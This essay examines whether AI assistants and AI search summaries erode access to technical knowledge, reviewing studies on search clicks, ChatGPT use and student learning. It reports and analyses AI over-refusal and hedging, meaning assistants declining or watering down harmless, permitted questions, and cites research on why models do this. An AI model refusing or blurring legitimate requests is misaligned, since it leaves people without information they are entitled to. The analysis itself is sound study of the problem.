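# AI assistants, search and textbooks: will technical knowledge stay accessible?

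## What it means to have access to technical knowledge

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chatbot or agent built on a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text in reply. People increasingly bring assistants the technical questions they used to take to search engines, textbooks and online forums. Assistants decline some of these questions, answer others vaguely, and sometimes pass one to a weaker model. If the older sources decline in the meantime, the public could lose practical access to knowledge that nobody banned. Future models could then lack some of that knowledge too, because they learn largely from what people publish.

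### One question, asked in four places

One example of technical knowledge is why it is dangerous to mix bleach with ammonia. Supermarkets sell both, and people hurt themselves with cleaning products. An article from UC San Diego describes a sharp rise in calls to North American poison centres about household cleaners early in the COVID-19 pandemic. One caller made a similar mistake when she filled her sink with bleach and vinegar to wash her produce. She went to the emergency room after inhaling chlorine.

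The warning not to mix bleach with other cleaners is free and takes a minute to find. The Washington State Department of Health's *Dangers of Mixing Bleach with Cleaners* names the toxic gases, chloramines, and lists the symptoms. The Ontario Poison Centre's *Bleach* also says that bleach gives off chloramine gas when mixed with ammonia and chlorine gas when mixed with an acid such as vinegar. An explanation of why these reactions happen is harder to find.

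A chemistry textbook is probably the most reliable source, since editors and reviewers have checked it. But the reader has to buy it or go to a library, and has to know that bleach may be indexed under "hypochlorite". The notation can also be hard to follow. A schoolteacher whose class was preparing presentations once wrote to NEWTON, an online community for science teachers at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. The teacher knew that mixing bleach and ammonia gives off chloramine, but the class "cannot find the complete equation anywhere". *Bleach and Ammonia* gives two answers, one from Calder and one from Barrans. Calder's has three steps, in which chlorine atoms replace the hydrogen atoms of ammonia one at a time. Barrans's is a single line that starts from hypochlorous acid instead of hypochlorite. The two are compatible because hypochlorous acid is hypochlorite with a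 hydrogen ion attached, but a reader needs to know some chemistry to see that.

A search engine is faster, but it doesn't check that the pages it ranks are correct. In *This is some bad chemistry*, Blecht (2003), a chemistry instructor, describes a student's question about bleach and ammonia. A Google search turned up *The Dangers of Mixing Bleach and Ammonia*, an entry in h2g2, a guide written by volunteers. Blecht was ready to pass it on, but on a closer look found "many, many errors". The entry listed chlorine gas first among the products. Blecht objected that mixing bleach with ammonia alone releases no chlorine, and that the real products are also deadly. The student would presumably not have noticed the errors. In 2023, an Ohio State University course email, *Why you don't mix NH3 and bleach*, was still referring students to the same page. Other searches lead to a paywall, where the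 reader can see that an answer exists but can't read it.

The thread that Blecht's post started also shows what a forum can do. One reply fairly objected that one of the chloramines is unstable and may itself break down into nitrogen and chlorine, which would explain the smell people report, but nobody in the thread settled the point. Another person asked how to survive the fumes and got no answer there, and a self-described professor then claimed that the reaction produces raspberry Kool-Aid.

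Stricter forums keep out poor contributions, but they can also turn away beginners. Chemistry Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, has a policy on "homework questions", which include self-study problems as well as school assignments. Askers must show their work and narrow the problem to the concept they are struggling with. The policy tells members to downvote, comment on or vote to close "bad" homework questions. These rules are reasonable, because a focused question helps the next reader and the volunteers have limited time. But a beginner often has no work to show, and the teacher's question, which simply requested an equation, might have been closed.

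An assistant removes most of these obstacles. It replies in seconds, in ordinary language, and the asker can follow up with questions like "what is hypochlorite?" as often as necessary. It can also be wrong, with no other commenters below its answer to object. And it can decline to answer, though on this question it probably shouldn't. Anthropic discusses nearly the same question in the constitution it wrote to guide the behaviour of its model, Claude. It imagines 1,000 people asking which household chemicals combine to make a dangerous gas. Most are curious or want to stay safe, and the information is easy to find, so Anthropic thinks it is probably fine for Claude to explain what not to combine and why. It wants Claude to be more hesitant if someone asks for detailed step-by-step instructions for making such gases.

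### Existence, legality and practical access

Practical access means that an ordinary person can find, understand and use a piece of knowledge without spending more time or money than they are willing to. It depends on the person as well as the knowledge. For a while, the equation for chloramine was accessible to a chemist but not to the teacher.

Having access to knowledge is different from the knowledge existing somewhere. The equation was in libraries the whole time the class was looking for it. "It's all in the library" is therefore a weak reply to someone who has lost practical access, and a weak objection to safety limits. A developer that withholds something a determined person could find elsewhere may still stop people who won't make that effort, some of whom might have done harm.

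Information can also be legal to read but hard to get. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas without interference by public authority", but a private company that declines to answer a chemistry question is not a public authority. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses Marciel's argument that democratic citizens have a right to information, which puts duties on journalists and governments, though Marciel admits that its practical implications are hard to pin down. Laws can also affect what a model will answer. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which treats language models as gatekeepers of information much as earlier research treated search engines, interprets many refusals by the Chinese model DeepSeek as compliance with Chinese law. For most technical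 questions, though, reading the answer is legal, and the obstacles are cost, difficulty and the choices of whoever runs the source.

### Where an assistant's answer can be limited

Those choices enter at four places, and it helps to take them in the order in which they act.

Training is the earliest stage at which technical knowledge can be left out of an AI assistant. A model learns from text its developer collects, which may lack facts that are behind a paywall or were never written down. Developers can also deliberately remove hazardous material before training, which is called training-data filtering. A user who asks about the removed material may then get an incomplete or wrong answer, and may not be able to tell that the omission was deliberate.

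Access also depends on what the developer trains the model to decline. OpenAI (2025) sets out its rules in the Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The hard cases involve dual-use information, which serves legitimate work but can also cause serious harm. Chloramines are a mild example. They hurt people who mix cleaners, but they can also disinfect drinking water, as the McGill Office for Science and Society explains in *Why should cleaning products that contain ammonia not be mixed with hypochlorite*. For dual-use information, OpenAI wants its models to give neutral facts without step-by-step instructions, calculations or strategic insights that could increase the harm. A model may describe methamphetamine and its dangers in general terms, but may not give quantities, temperatures or durations, even for a historical or educational purpose. OpenAI updated the Model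 Spec in August 2026, and the summary of changes in its *Model Release Notes* does not mention this rule.

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system, separate from the main model, that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes some of them. It can do this even when the main model might have answered.

The usage policy differs because it governs people. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) stresses that the Spec covers the model and not the whole product, which also includes usage policies, monitoring and enforcement. In one of the Spec's examples, a shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods should get an answer, even though a thief could ask the same thing. OpenAI treats the thief's request as human misuse, for which it can act against the user's account. A strict usage policy can therefore allow a more open model, since the company has another way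 to respond to abuse, but it can also make legitimate users nervous about asking.

Users can find it hard to tell these limits apart. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, which studied political criticism rather than technical questions, warns that differences in how models refuse could add to users' confusion. Someone who can't tell a gap in training from a deliberate block doesn't know whether to rephrase the question, switch assistants or go to the library.

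### Refusal, over-refusal, hedging and fallback

An assistant refuses a request when the model declines to answer or a separate filter blocks the answer. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline, then offer to help appeal the insurer's decision.

Over-refusal means refusing a request that is harmless by the developer's own standard. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes such mistakes to training on harmful requests paired with refusals. Those requests also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to treat both the harmful and the harmless wording as cues to refuse. It then refuses innocent requests that contain the same harmless wording.

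Counting over-refusals by the developer's own standard can miss some of what the public loses. *Blind Refusal* (2026) looks at requests for help in getting round unjust or absurd rules. These involve real rule-breaking, so a model that refuses hasn't misclassified a safe request as dangerous. The paper instead criticizes the model for refusing without assessing whether the rule deserved obedience. A count of over-refusals also doesn't measure how much harm the correct refusals prevented.

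Hedging is answering with disclaimers, vagueness or omissions that make the answer less usable. An assistant would be hedging if it answered the bleach question with three sentences about reading labels and consulting a professional, and never mentioned chloramine. Researchers differ on whether to count such answers as refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) used human raters who were told to count an answer as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the core information. The bleach answer would be a refusal under that rule, but a test that looks only for phrases like "I can't help" would miss it. This difference alone could lead two studies to report quite different refusal rates for the same model.

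Some omissions are also deliberate and defensible, as in the rule on methamphetamine. The asker still needs to know that something is missing, so that they can look elsewhere. Anthropic wants Claude to say when it isn't fully helping, even if it doesn't explain why, and considers it a fault to give a watered-down answer without warning.

Fallback means that a less capable model answers a flagged request. For example, if a classifier flags a virology question to Claude Fable 5, a less capable Claude model may answer it. Anthropic's apps notify the user of the switch, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. How much the user loses depends on the question. The weaker model may explain what happens when bleach and ammonia mix just as well, but do noticeably worse on a drug design problem.

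### The worry as a chain of four claims

*Blind Refusal* contains nearly the whole worry in miniature. People have long pooled advice about bad rules in public forums, where it built up into a shared archive. If they move to private conversations with models that refuse such requests, the archive stops growing and may become harder to reach. Extended to technical knowledge in general, and to the models themselves, the argument has four parts:

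1. Assistants replace other sources.
2. Assistants withhold or blur some technical answers.
3. The other sources shrink.
4. Later models know less.

Assistants replace search, books and forums only if people use them instead of those sources, not alongside them. A student who asks an assistant about chloramine and then opens the textbook has not lost access to anything. If people go back to the older sources whenever an assistant fails them, the replacement is only partial, and it is weakest in the cases where relying on the assistant would most limit their access to knowledge.

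The claim that AI assistants withhold technical knowledge requires evidence that they refuse to give useful, lawful answers and that users can't get those answers with ordinary persistence. A collection of silly refusals isn't enough. If rephrasing the question or asking a rival assistant works, the refusal has delayed the user by only a minute. People with the skill and equipment can also use open-weight models, whose parameters can be downloaded and run without the developer's filters. Where an answer would give real help to someone planning mass harm, the limit is meant to withhold it, so the loss to legitimate users has to be weighed against the risk of that harm.

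Shrinkage has to mean a loss of content that people would have used. A forum can lose half its new questions without much damage if the missing ones were duplicates, and an archive that nobody adds to still holds its old answers. An old answer about mixing bleach and ammonia stays correct, but software changes every few months, so a programming forum that stops growing goes out of date much sooner. Assistants also have to be at least a large part of the cause. Stack Overflow, the programming site, has declined since ChatGPT appeared, but a site can lose contributors for other reasons, including its own rules.

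Developers can also train models on licensed books, writing commissioned from experts, users' conversations and problems with checkable answers. Later models will contain less knowledge only if these substitutes fall short, or if developers remove useful knowledge along with the hazardous kind.

The full worry depends on all four claims, so it weakens if any one of them is false. For example, someone who gave each claim an illustrative 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all four together about a 24% chance. Parts of the worry could remain even if one claim were false. If assistants answered every question but the forums still died, people would depend on a few companies for answers. Even if later models lost nothing, people could still have a harder time getting technical knowledge today.

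The links can also strengthen one another. A refusal matters little to the person asking while a good textbook, a search result and a forum thread are all a few minutes away, but it matters more as they disappear. Refusals could also become more common. One of Anthropic's reasons for letting Claude answer the question about household gases is that the information is freely available, so an answer adds little to what a malicious person could already do. If the public sources shrank, that reason would weaken, and the same rule, applied in good faith, would justify withholding more.

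## AI summaries and chatbots in place of web search

Assistants first have to replace other sources, which for most people means web search, where a question like the one about bleach used to start. People can now open a chatbot instead of a search engine, or read an AI summary within the search engine. Google introduced its short summaries, called AI Overviews, in 2024, and now puts them above the links on many results pages.

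### How many people use them

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots, 42% use them to search for information, and 60% read AI summaries at the top of search results (*American Trends Panel Wave 187*, 2026). Another 10% weren't sure whether they read the summaries. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about a quarter of those surveyed use chatbots every day.

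In August 2024 the share who had used a chatbot was 33%, but Pew has since changed the question. It originally asked only people who had heard of chatbots, and the wording was "Have you ever used" one. It later asked everyone "Do you ever use" one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once in 2023 and gave up could truthfully answer yes to the old question and no to the new one, so the new wording probably makes the growth look smaller than it was. The change in who was asked matters less, since people who have never heard of chatbots have rarely used one.

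Chatbot use among American adults falls with age. It is 66% among those under 30, 61% among those aged 30 to 49, 42% among those aged 50 to 64 and 23% among those 65 and older. Upper-income adults are also more likely to use chatbots than lower-income adults (66% versus 41%). Among non-users, 67% think it unlikely that they will use a chatbot in the next year, and 45% give distrust of its accuracy as a major reason for not using one. About half of American adults don't use chatbots, so chatbots haven't replaced any of their web searches, although some of these people read AI summaries when they search.

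It's harder to say what has happened among the other half, because the survey doesn't show whether chatbots replaced other sources or added to them. Suppose three people ask ChatGPT why bleach and ammonia are dangerous together. The first would otherwise have read a poison centre's page, the second would never have looked it up, and the third then reads the poison centre's page to check the answer. All three would tell Pew that they use chatbots to search for information, but only the first has replaced a source, and the second has gained access to information. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what the same people would have done without the assistant, which takes records of behaviour and preferably an experiment.

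### Clicks on pages with an AI summary

In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) tracked the web browsing of 900 consenting US adults throughout March 2025. They collected 68,879 distinct Google searches, about 18% of which produced an AI Overview. People clicked on a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source cited in the overview in only 1% of visits. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with an overview, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

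Google said the Pew study used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land's trade press report *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half*. The study's findings do warrant caution. Overviews appear more often on longer searches and on questions, and people who type a question may only want a quick fact and would have clicked less anyway. Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits, and the gap remained, but they don't claim that the overviews caused it. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, so some pages may have gained or lost an overview in between.

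*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) describes a randomised experiment that avoids most of these problems. Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 American Chrome users in January 2026, and each installed an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. The extension left Google unchanged for 396 of them. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview before it appeared and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the searches of the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Over 95% of the people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they had little reason to behave differently because of the experiment.

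| | Overviews shown | Overviews hidden | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks per search, where Google produced an overview | 0.38 | 0.61 | n/a |
| Clicks per search, where it produced none | 0.63 | 0.66 | n/a |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Searches with no click, all searches | 60% | 50% | 70% |

Google's AI overviews cut clicks on ordinary links to outside websites by about 38% on the searches where they appeared (39.8% in a later version, Agarwal 2026). Across all searches, the loss was closer to a fifth, because Google produced an overview for only about 42% of them. The overall loss will grow if Google shows overviews more often.

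The second row of the table checks the method. The two groups should have behaved alike on searches with no overview to hide, and they did. The table also eases the doubt about Pew's study. When the extension hid the overviews, people clicked almost as often on those searches (0.61) as on searches that never had one (0.66). So, at least in this sample, it doesn't seem that people would rarely have clicked on those searches anyway.

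Nearly all of the effect on clicks came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Overviews lower down had no effect. Google doesn't place them at random, though, so the kind of search may explain part of this gap. The effect was larger for people over 37 and for those comfortable with AI tools. The age result is more surprising, given how few older people use chatbots. Perhaps summaries that appear automatically reach people who would never open ChatGPT.

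The two groups made about the same number of searches, roughly 100 each over the two weeks, so easier searching did not lead people to search more and make up for the lost clicks. Both groups also rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. Agarwal and Sen conclude that overviews divert traffic from websites without measurably improving searchers' experience. The ratings seem to support this, but overviews may have saved participants some time without their noticing, much as they failed to notice that the overviews had gone.

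People who stopped seeing AI overviews went back to the links straight away, although most didn't know anything had changed. Google's users would probably do the same if it declined to show a summary for a chemistry question. Search engine summaries therefore only partly replace the older sources, which are still linked on the same page.

The AI Mode group is the closest the experiment came to assigning people to a chatbot, because AI Mode, like a chatbot, doesn't leave a list of links under its answer. This group clicked through to websites less than either of the others, even though Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search, which should have raised the group's click rate. But many of its members dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get ordinary search back, which suggests that plenty of people still wanted a list of links in early 2026. Those who stayed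 rated the experience at about 3 out of 5. The click figures therefore come from people who put up with AI Mode, and they can't show how a chatbot would change everyone's habits.

AI answers may affect newspaper sites differently. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment that The Washington Post ran on its own search page in late 2024. Of 37,561 readers, 10,922 saw an AI answer, citing up to five of the newspaper's articles, above the usual results. The paper concludes that AI search made readers' collective attention more diverse. AI answers can apparently distribute reading more widely as well as replace it, but a newspaper that summarises its own articles has every reason to send readers on to them, whereas Google's overviews mostly draw on other people's pages.

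### Searches after people take up ChatGPT

Someone who asks a chatbot may never reach a page of search results. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) looks for this in the desktop browsing records of a large panel of US households from October 2024 to July 2025. During those months, ChatGPT gained a web search feature, which lets it draw on current web pages as well as what the model learned in training.

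People went on to an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. The comparison isn't quite fair, because many ChatGPT sessions involve tasks that don't require a website, such as drafting an email. Shi and colleagues couldn't see what people typed, so they roughly inferred the task from the other sites a household visited in the surrounding half hour. Adjusting for this barely changed the gap. People were most likely to click through from ChatGPT when they were also browsing sites for software developers (13.6%) or academic research (12.9%). Technical users seem to check sources more than others, but most of their sessions still ended without a visit to an outside website.

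In the first four weeks after households began using ChatGPT regularly, they made about nine more searches a week on Google, Bing and Yahoo than expected from a comparison with households that took it up later. The number then fell, and after 20 to 30 weeks it was about 39% below its earlier level. Households seem to have used ChatGPT in addition to search at first, then in place of some searches. However, people often take up ChatGPT because something in their lives has changed. A person looking for a job might use both ChatGPT and search heavily for a month and then need neither, which would produce the same pattern without any replacement.

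To get round this, Shi and colleagues used a change that the households didn't choose. On 5 February 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. The researchers compared 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account to 429 that used Google's Gemini instead. ChatGPT use went up, but the researchers detected no change in ordinary searches overall. But the households that had searched least before made 3.7 fewer searches a week, a drop of about 36%, while the heavier searchers showed no clear change.

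The lighter searchers had more often used search to reach online tools, such as a maths solver, and companies' product pages. A chatbot can solve the problem or describe the product itself. The heavier searchers more often went to social media, where a summary can't replace watching a video. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because the estimates for particular kinds of website changed with the statistical method. If it is right, chatbots can replace many technical searches, such as one for an explanation of chloramine, because they can give the full answer.

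### Has search held up?

There is good evidence that people still use search engines. In a panel of households, the share that used Google stayed near 49% over ten months, while the share that used ChatGPT rose from 4.6% to a peak of about 7.9%. But the panel covers only desktop computers, and its records end in July 2025. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only requests that trigger a web search. Shi and colleagues cite this claim from a news report and point out that the report doesn't give a source for the Google figure.

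People can also keep using Google but visit fewer websites from it. In the first four months of 2026, as many as 68% of US Google searches ended without a click to a website, according to a SparkToro analysis reported by UCLA Anderson Review. AI did not cause all of these. In the experiment by Agarwal and Sen, half of all searches ended without a click even when the extension hid the overviews. Google had been answering simple questions on its results page for years before it added AI.

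Assistants now search the web and cite what they find, but not consistently. The share of ChatGPT sessions with web search ranged from 15% to 66.3% between October 2024 and February 2026, according to figures from the marketing software company Semrush in MediaPost's *Search Fills The Gaps For AI Chat*. It fell every month from November 2025 to February 2026. People also rarely follow the citations, as the 1% in Pew's study suggests. Three quarters of the households in the panel that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to any other site in ten months.

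Citations are still useful to the few people who open them, particularly on technical questions where an error could be serious. Web search also lets an assistant look up facts that the model never learned in training. But someone still has to publish the pages and keep them up to date, so citations and web search protect people's access only while the older sources survive.

### How much of the use is technical

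The studies of searching had no data on what people asked their chatbots, but OpenAI has this data for ChatGPT. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used AI classifiers to sort one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, so that no researcher read the messages. Most of the team worked at OpenAI. The sample covers adults with personal accounts from May 2024 to June 2025.

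"Seeking information" grew from 14% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to 24% a year later. "Practical guidance", which includes tutoring and teaching (10.2% of all messages) and general how-to advice (8.5%), stayed at about 29%. "Technical help", which covers programming, calculation and data analysis, fell from 12% to about 5%. The number of technical messages still roughly doubled, because total messages grew more than fivefold over the same year. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that the share fell because programmers had moved to other AI tools.

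These categories describe kinds of request, not subjects like chemistry. A question about chloramine could count as tutoring, how-to advice or seeking information, depending on how the person phrased it. Tutoring, how-to advice and technical help together make up about 26% of messages over the whole period. That total includes how-to advice that isn't technical and leaves out technical facts that people simply looked up. A fair guess is that technical and how-to questions make up perhaps a quarter of what people ask.

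More recent figures haven't changed the general picture. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) still lists practical guidance, writing and information-seeking as the leading uses among more than a billion users. *Signals individual data* (2026), which runs to September 2026, excludes OpenAI's business accounts and its coding tool, Codex. OpenAI warns that these data probably underrepresent technical use.

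Chatterji and colleagues describe information-seeking with ChatGPT as a very close substitute for web search. David Deming, a co-author, told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that it is "basically the same thing as Google search". They mean that the requests are of the same kind, which is plausible, but that doesn't show that each message replaced a search. Tutoring in particular may often be additional use, because many people who ask ChatGPT to explain a chemical reaction could never have paid a tutor to do it.

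### Losing the visit and losing the knowledge

Nearly all of this evidence concerns visits to pages, and a lost visit may not leave the reader worse informed. Someone who reads an accurate summary about bleach learns not to mix it with ammonia, and learns it faster than by opening the poison centre's page.

A lost visit can matter later, though. Many websites depend on advertising, which needs readers, and others, such as Wikipedia, depend on readers who become contributors. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies how AI Overviews affect Wikipedia's traffic. If a page goes out of date or disappears because too few people visit it, anyone who looks for it later loses that knowledge, including people whose assistant has just refused to answer.

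Readers can also miss information right away if the summary is wrong or leaves something out. For example, a summary might warn of toxic gas but omit the symptoms listed by the Washington State health department. A reader who doesn't know the list exists has no reason to click through to it. This matters most for health questions. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit of searches about baby care and pregnancy in which the AI overviews were inconsistent and often lacked medical warnings.

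It is much less clear how often this happens to people with technical questions. Participants who saw overviews rated the information as highly as those who didn't, which could mean that the summaries lost nothing important or that people couldn't tell what was missing. Agarwal and Sen didn't test what participants had learned. Measuring that requires a test, which is easier to give to students.

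## Students who use chatbots in place of textbooks

Students have taken up chatbots faster than the general public. Stephenson and Armstrong report in *New HEPI and Kortext Report* that 95% of British full-time undergraduates use AI and 94% use it for assessed work. They surveyed 1,054 students for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, with sponsorship from Kortext, which sells digital textbooks. In 2024 the share who used AI was 66%, according to The Decoder's *95% of UK students now use AI*. Use was lower at St. Olaf College in the United States, where 28% of students said they had never used AI and only 13% used it often or very often, according to the college's *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026).

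These figures don't show how many students have stopped using textbooks. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) reports that in the previous year's British survey, students most often used AI to explain concepts, summarise articles and suggest research ideas. A summary may replace the article, but a student who asks for an explanation may well be reading the textbook too.

### What students have stopped doing

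Homework records give a better idea of what chatbots replace. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compares ten years of data on two kinds of problem in ALEKS, an online mathematics programme from the textbook publisher McGraw Hill. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer, but they have to solve a graph problem by moving a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by about 27% relative to graph problems. The drop was 31% for high-school students, and there was no detectable change for fifth-graders. On ALEKS placement tests, there was a smaller drop when students worked unsupervised and none when they were supervised.

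These students were still taking a structured course. They seem to have kept the course and handed some of its exercises to a chatbot.

Chegg, an American company known for selling homework help, has lost revenue as students have turned to chatbots. Its revenue fell 39% in 2025, to $376.9 million, according to AlphaStreet's *Chegg Q4 2025 Earnings Soar New Strategy Stuns Market*. In the last quarter it was $72.7 million, 49% less than a year earlier. Chegg's skills-training business grew by 11% in that quarter, so revenue from its older academic business must have fallen by well over half.

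Chatbots that answer the same questions for free are the most obvious explanation for Chegg's falling revenue, but revenue figures can't separate their effect from that of Google's AI Overviews or Chegg's own decisions. Chegg is also a poor proxy for textbooks, because a student who copied solutions from Chegg in 2021 and now copies them from ChatGPT hasn't given up any structured learning.

### Better practice, worse exams

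*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on what students learn from chatbots. It involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty mathematics classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes the design. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's material. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group also had GPT Base, a plain chatbot much like ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints without giving away the answer. All the students then sat an exam without AI.

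During practice, students with GPT Base solved 48% more problems correctly than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more, according to KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests*. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% worse than the textbook group, and Bastani and colleagues conclude that these students had used the chatbot as a "crutch". GPT Tutor's hints removed this harm, but its users scored only about as well as the textbook group despite their larger gains in practice.

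Students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so the results can't show what they remembered months later. The researchers also loaded the practice problems into the chatbot, which made it unusually easy to get an answer. Today's models make fewer math mistakes than GPT-4 did, which could make their explanations better and copying more tempting.

A more recent trial in a course on mathematical proof found a milder version of the same pattern. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) compares 75 students who got early access to AI help with 78 who got it later. Early access raised homework scores by about 2.6 points. On the midterm, which everyone took without AI, the early group averaged 70.0 and the later group 71.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

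Both trials were short, but Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, used up to 30 months of records on 26,811 secondary pupils in a county in central China. They compared how pupils' marks changed after they started using AI with the marks of pupils who never used it. After six months, homework scores had risen by 18% and the time per assignment had dropped from 64 minutes to 45, but scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Among pupils who had used AI for two years or more, scores fell by 24% on the high-school entrance exam and by 18% on the college entrance exam.

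The fall in monthly scores equals 1.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the bottom tenth. This is a huge effect, and there are reasons to doubt its size. Nobody assigned pupils to use AI, and they reported from memory when they had started, although teachers told them to check their registration dates. Some gave October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. This group already shows a loss of about 25% in early 2023, when ChatGPT was banned in mainland China and Doubao, now one of the most popular chatbots there, didn't exist yet. The time pupils saved on homework was also only 5–6% of their weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues reply that pupils learn more per hour from practice than from other study, and that those who use AI to do their homework probably use it to do other schoolwork too.

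The ALEKS records also suggest a loss, but a smaller one. On supervised questions that the system assigned at random, college students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who would once have got 70% of word problems right would now get about 64%. The estimate is imprecise (anywhere from 2% to 44%), the researchers couldn't see who had used AI, and four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill.

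The Chinese AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores. The losses were concentrated among the other AI users, about four in five, who after the first few months were finishing homework faster than even the fastest non-users. The damage seems to come mainly from skipping the work, though pupils who kept working may also have differed in other ways, such as having stricter parents.

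### Chatbot summaries compared with web links

Students doing homework have answers they can copy and a reason to do so. People who look something up for themselves have less reason to copy, but they may still learn less from a chatbot's summary than from a web search. Melumad and Yun tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants (*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, 2025).

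Study participants learned about a topic from a chatbot or web search, then wrote advice on it for someone else. They could search or ask follow-up questions for as long as they liked. Those who used a chatbot felt they had learned less and put less effort into the advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic, according to the extracts in Briefly's *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*. infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025) reports that in one experiment, 1,501 readers who didn't know where the advice came from found the chatbot users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy.

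The difference held even when the chatbot and the web pages gave the same core facts. Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people who open links learn from having to find, compare and combine the information themselves.

However, written advice is a less direct measure of knowledge than a test would have been. Participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice, according to PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*, so chatbot users may have known more than they bothered to write down.

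### A trial that found gains

In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that students with access to AI did better on a test. They recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States in spring 2025. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay about it. Everyone got a short introductory reading and could use the web. About half, chosen at random, could also use AI and had a ChatGPT account open in front of them. About 70% of this group used it.

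On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been free to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. That is 0.28 standard deviations, or about a third of a question on a five-question test. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher on a longer test, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Their unaided essays were also somewhat better.

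Part of the gain on the first test may come from cheating. Students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules on that test, and excluding everyone who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so the smaller gain found there is more trustworthy.

How students used ChatGPT seems to have mattered. Of those who used it, 61% worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, and were still ahead of the control group a week later. Another 9% had it do the work for them. They handed in much better essays that day, but their advantage was gone a week later. This second group was tiny, and students chose how to use the tool, so the evidence is only suggestive.

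The fixed time limit probably explains much of the contrast with the Chinese study. Students in the laboratory had little to gain by finishing early, and they spent more of their time reading and searching than the control group did. At home, they could have stopped early. Contractor and Reyes say that their result doesn't mean that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall.

However, Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments that tested students without AI and also found a gain, averaging 0.19 standard deviations. A better-known review of 51 studies claimed larger benefits from ChatGPT, but the journal retracted it over discrepancies in the analysis, according to the National Education Policy Center (NEPC). Gains may also fade or reverse. In a Brazilian trial by Barcaui, business students who had studied with unrestricted ChatGPT remembered 11 percentage points less after about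 six weeks (discussed in maroffo's 2026 blog post *The word permanent isn't in the paper*).

### What a textbook adds to an answer

A textbook puts topics in order, so a chemistry student has usually read about ions, acids and oxidation before reaching bleach, and already knows what hypochlorite is. A textbook also covers questions the reader wouldn't have thought to ask. Someone who asks an assistant only about bleach and ammonia can get a correct answer and still pour vinegar into a sink full of bleach. A good assistant may well mention vinegar unprompted, but it usually has little information about what the person has already learned.

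In electronics, topics depend on one another. A beginner who asks a chatbot why an LED burned out can learn from one reply that the circuit needs a resistor. Choosing the right resistor requires Ohm's law, and applying it correctly requires some idea of how a diode behaves. The beginner could ask about both, but first has to find out that they exist.

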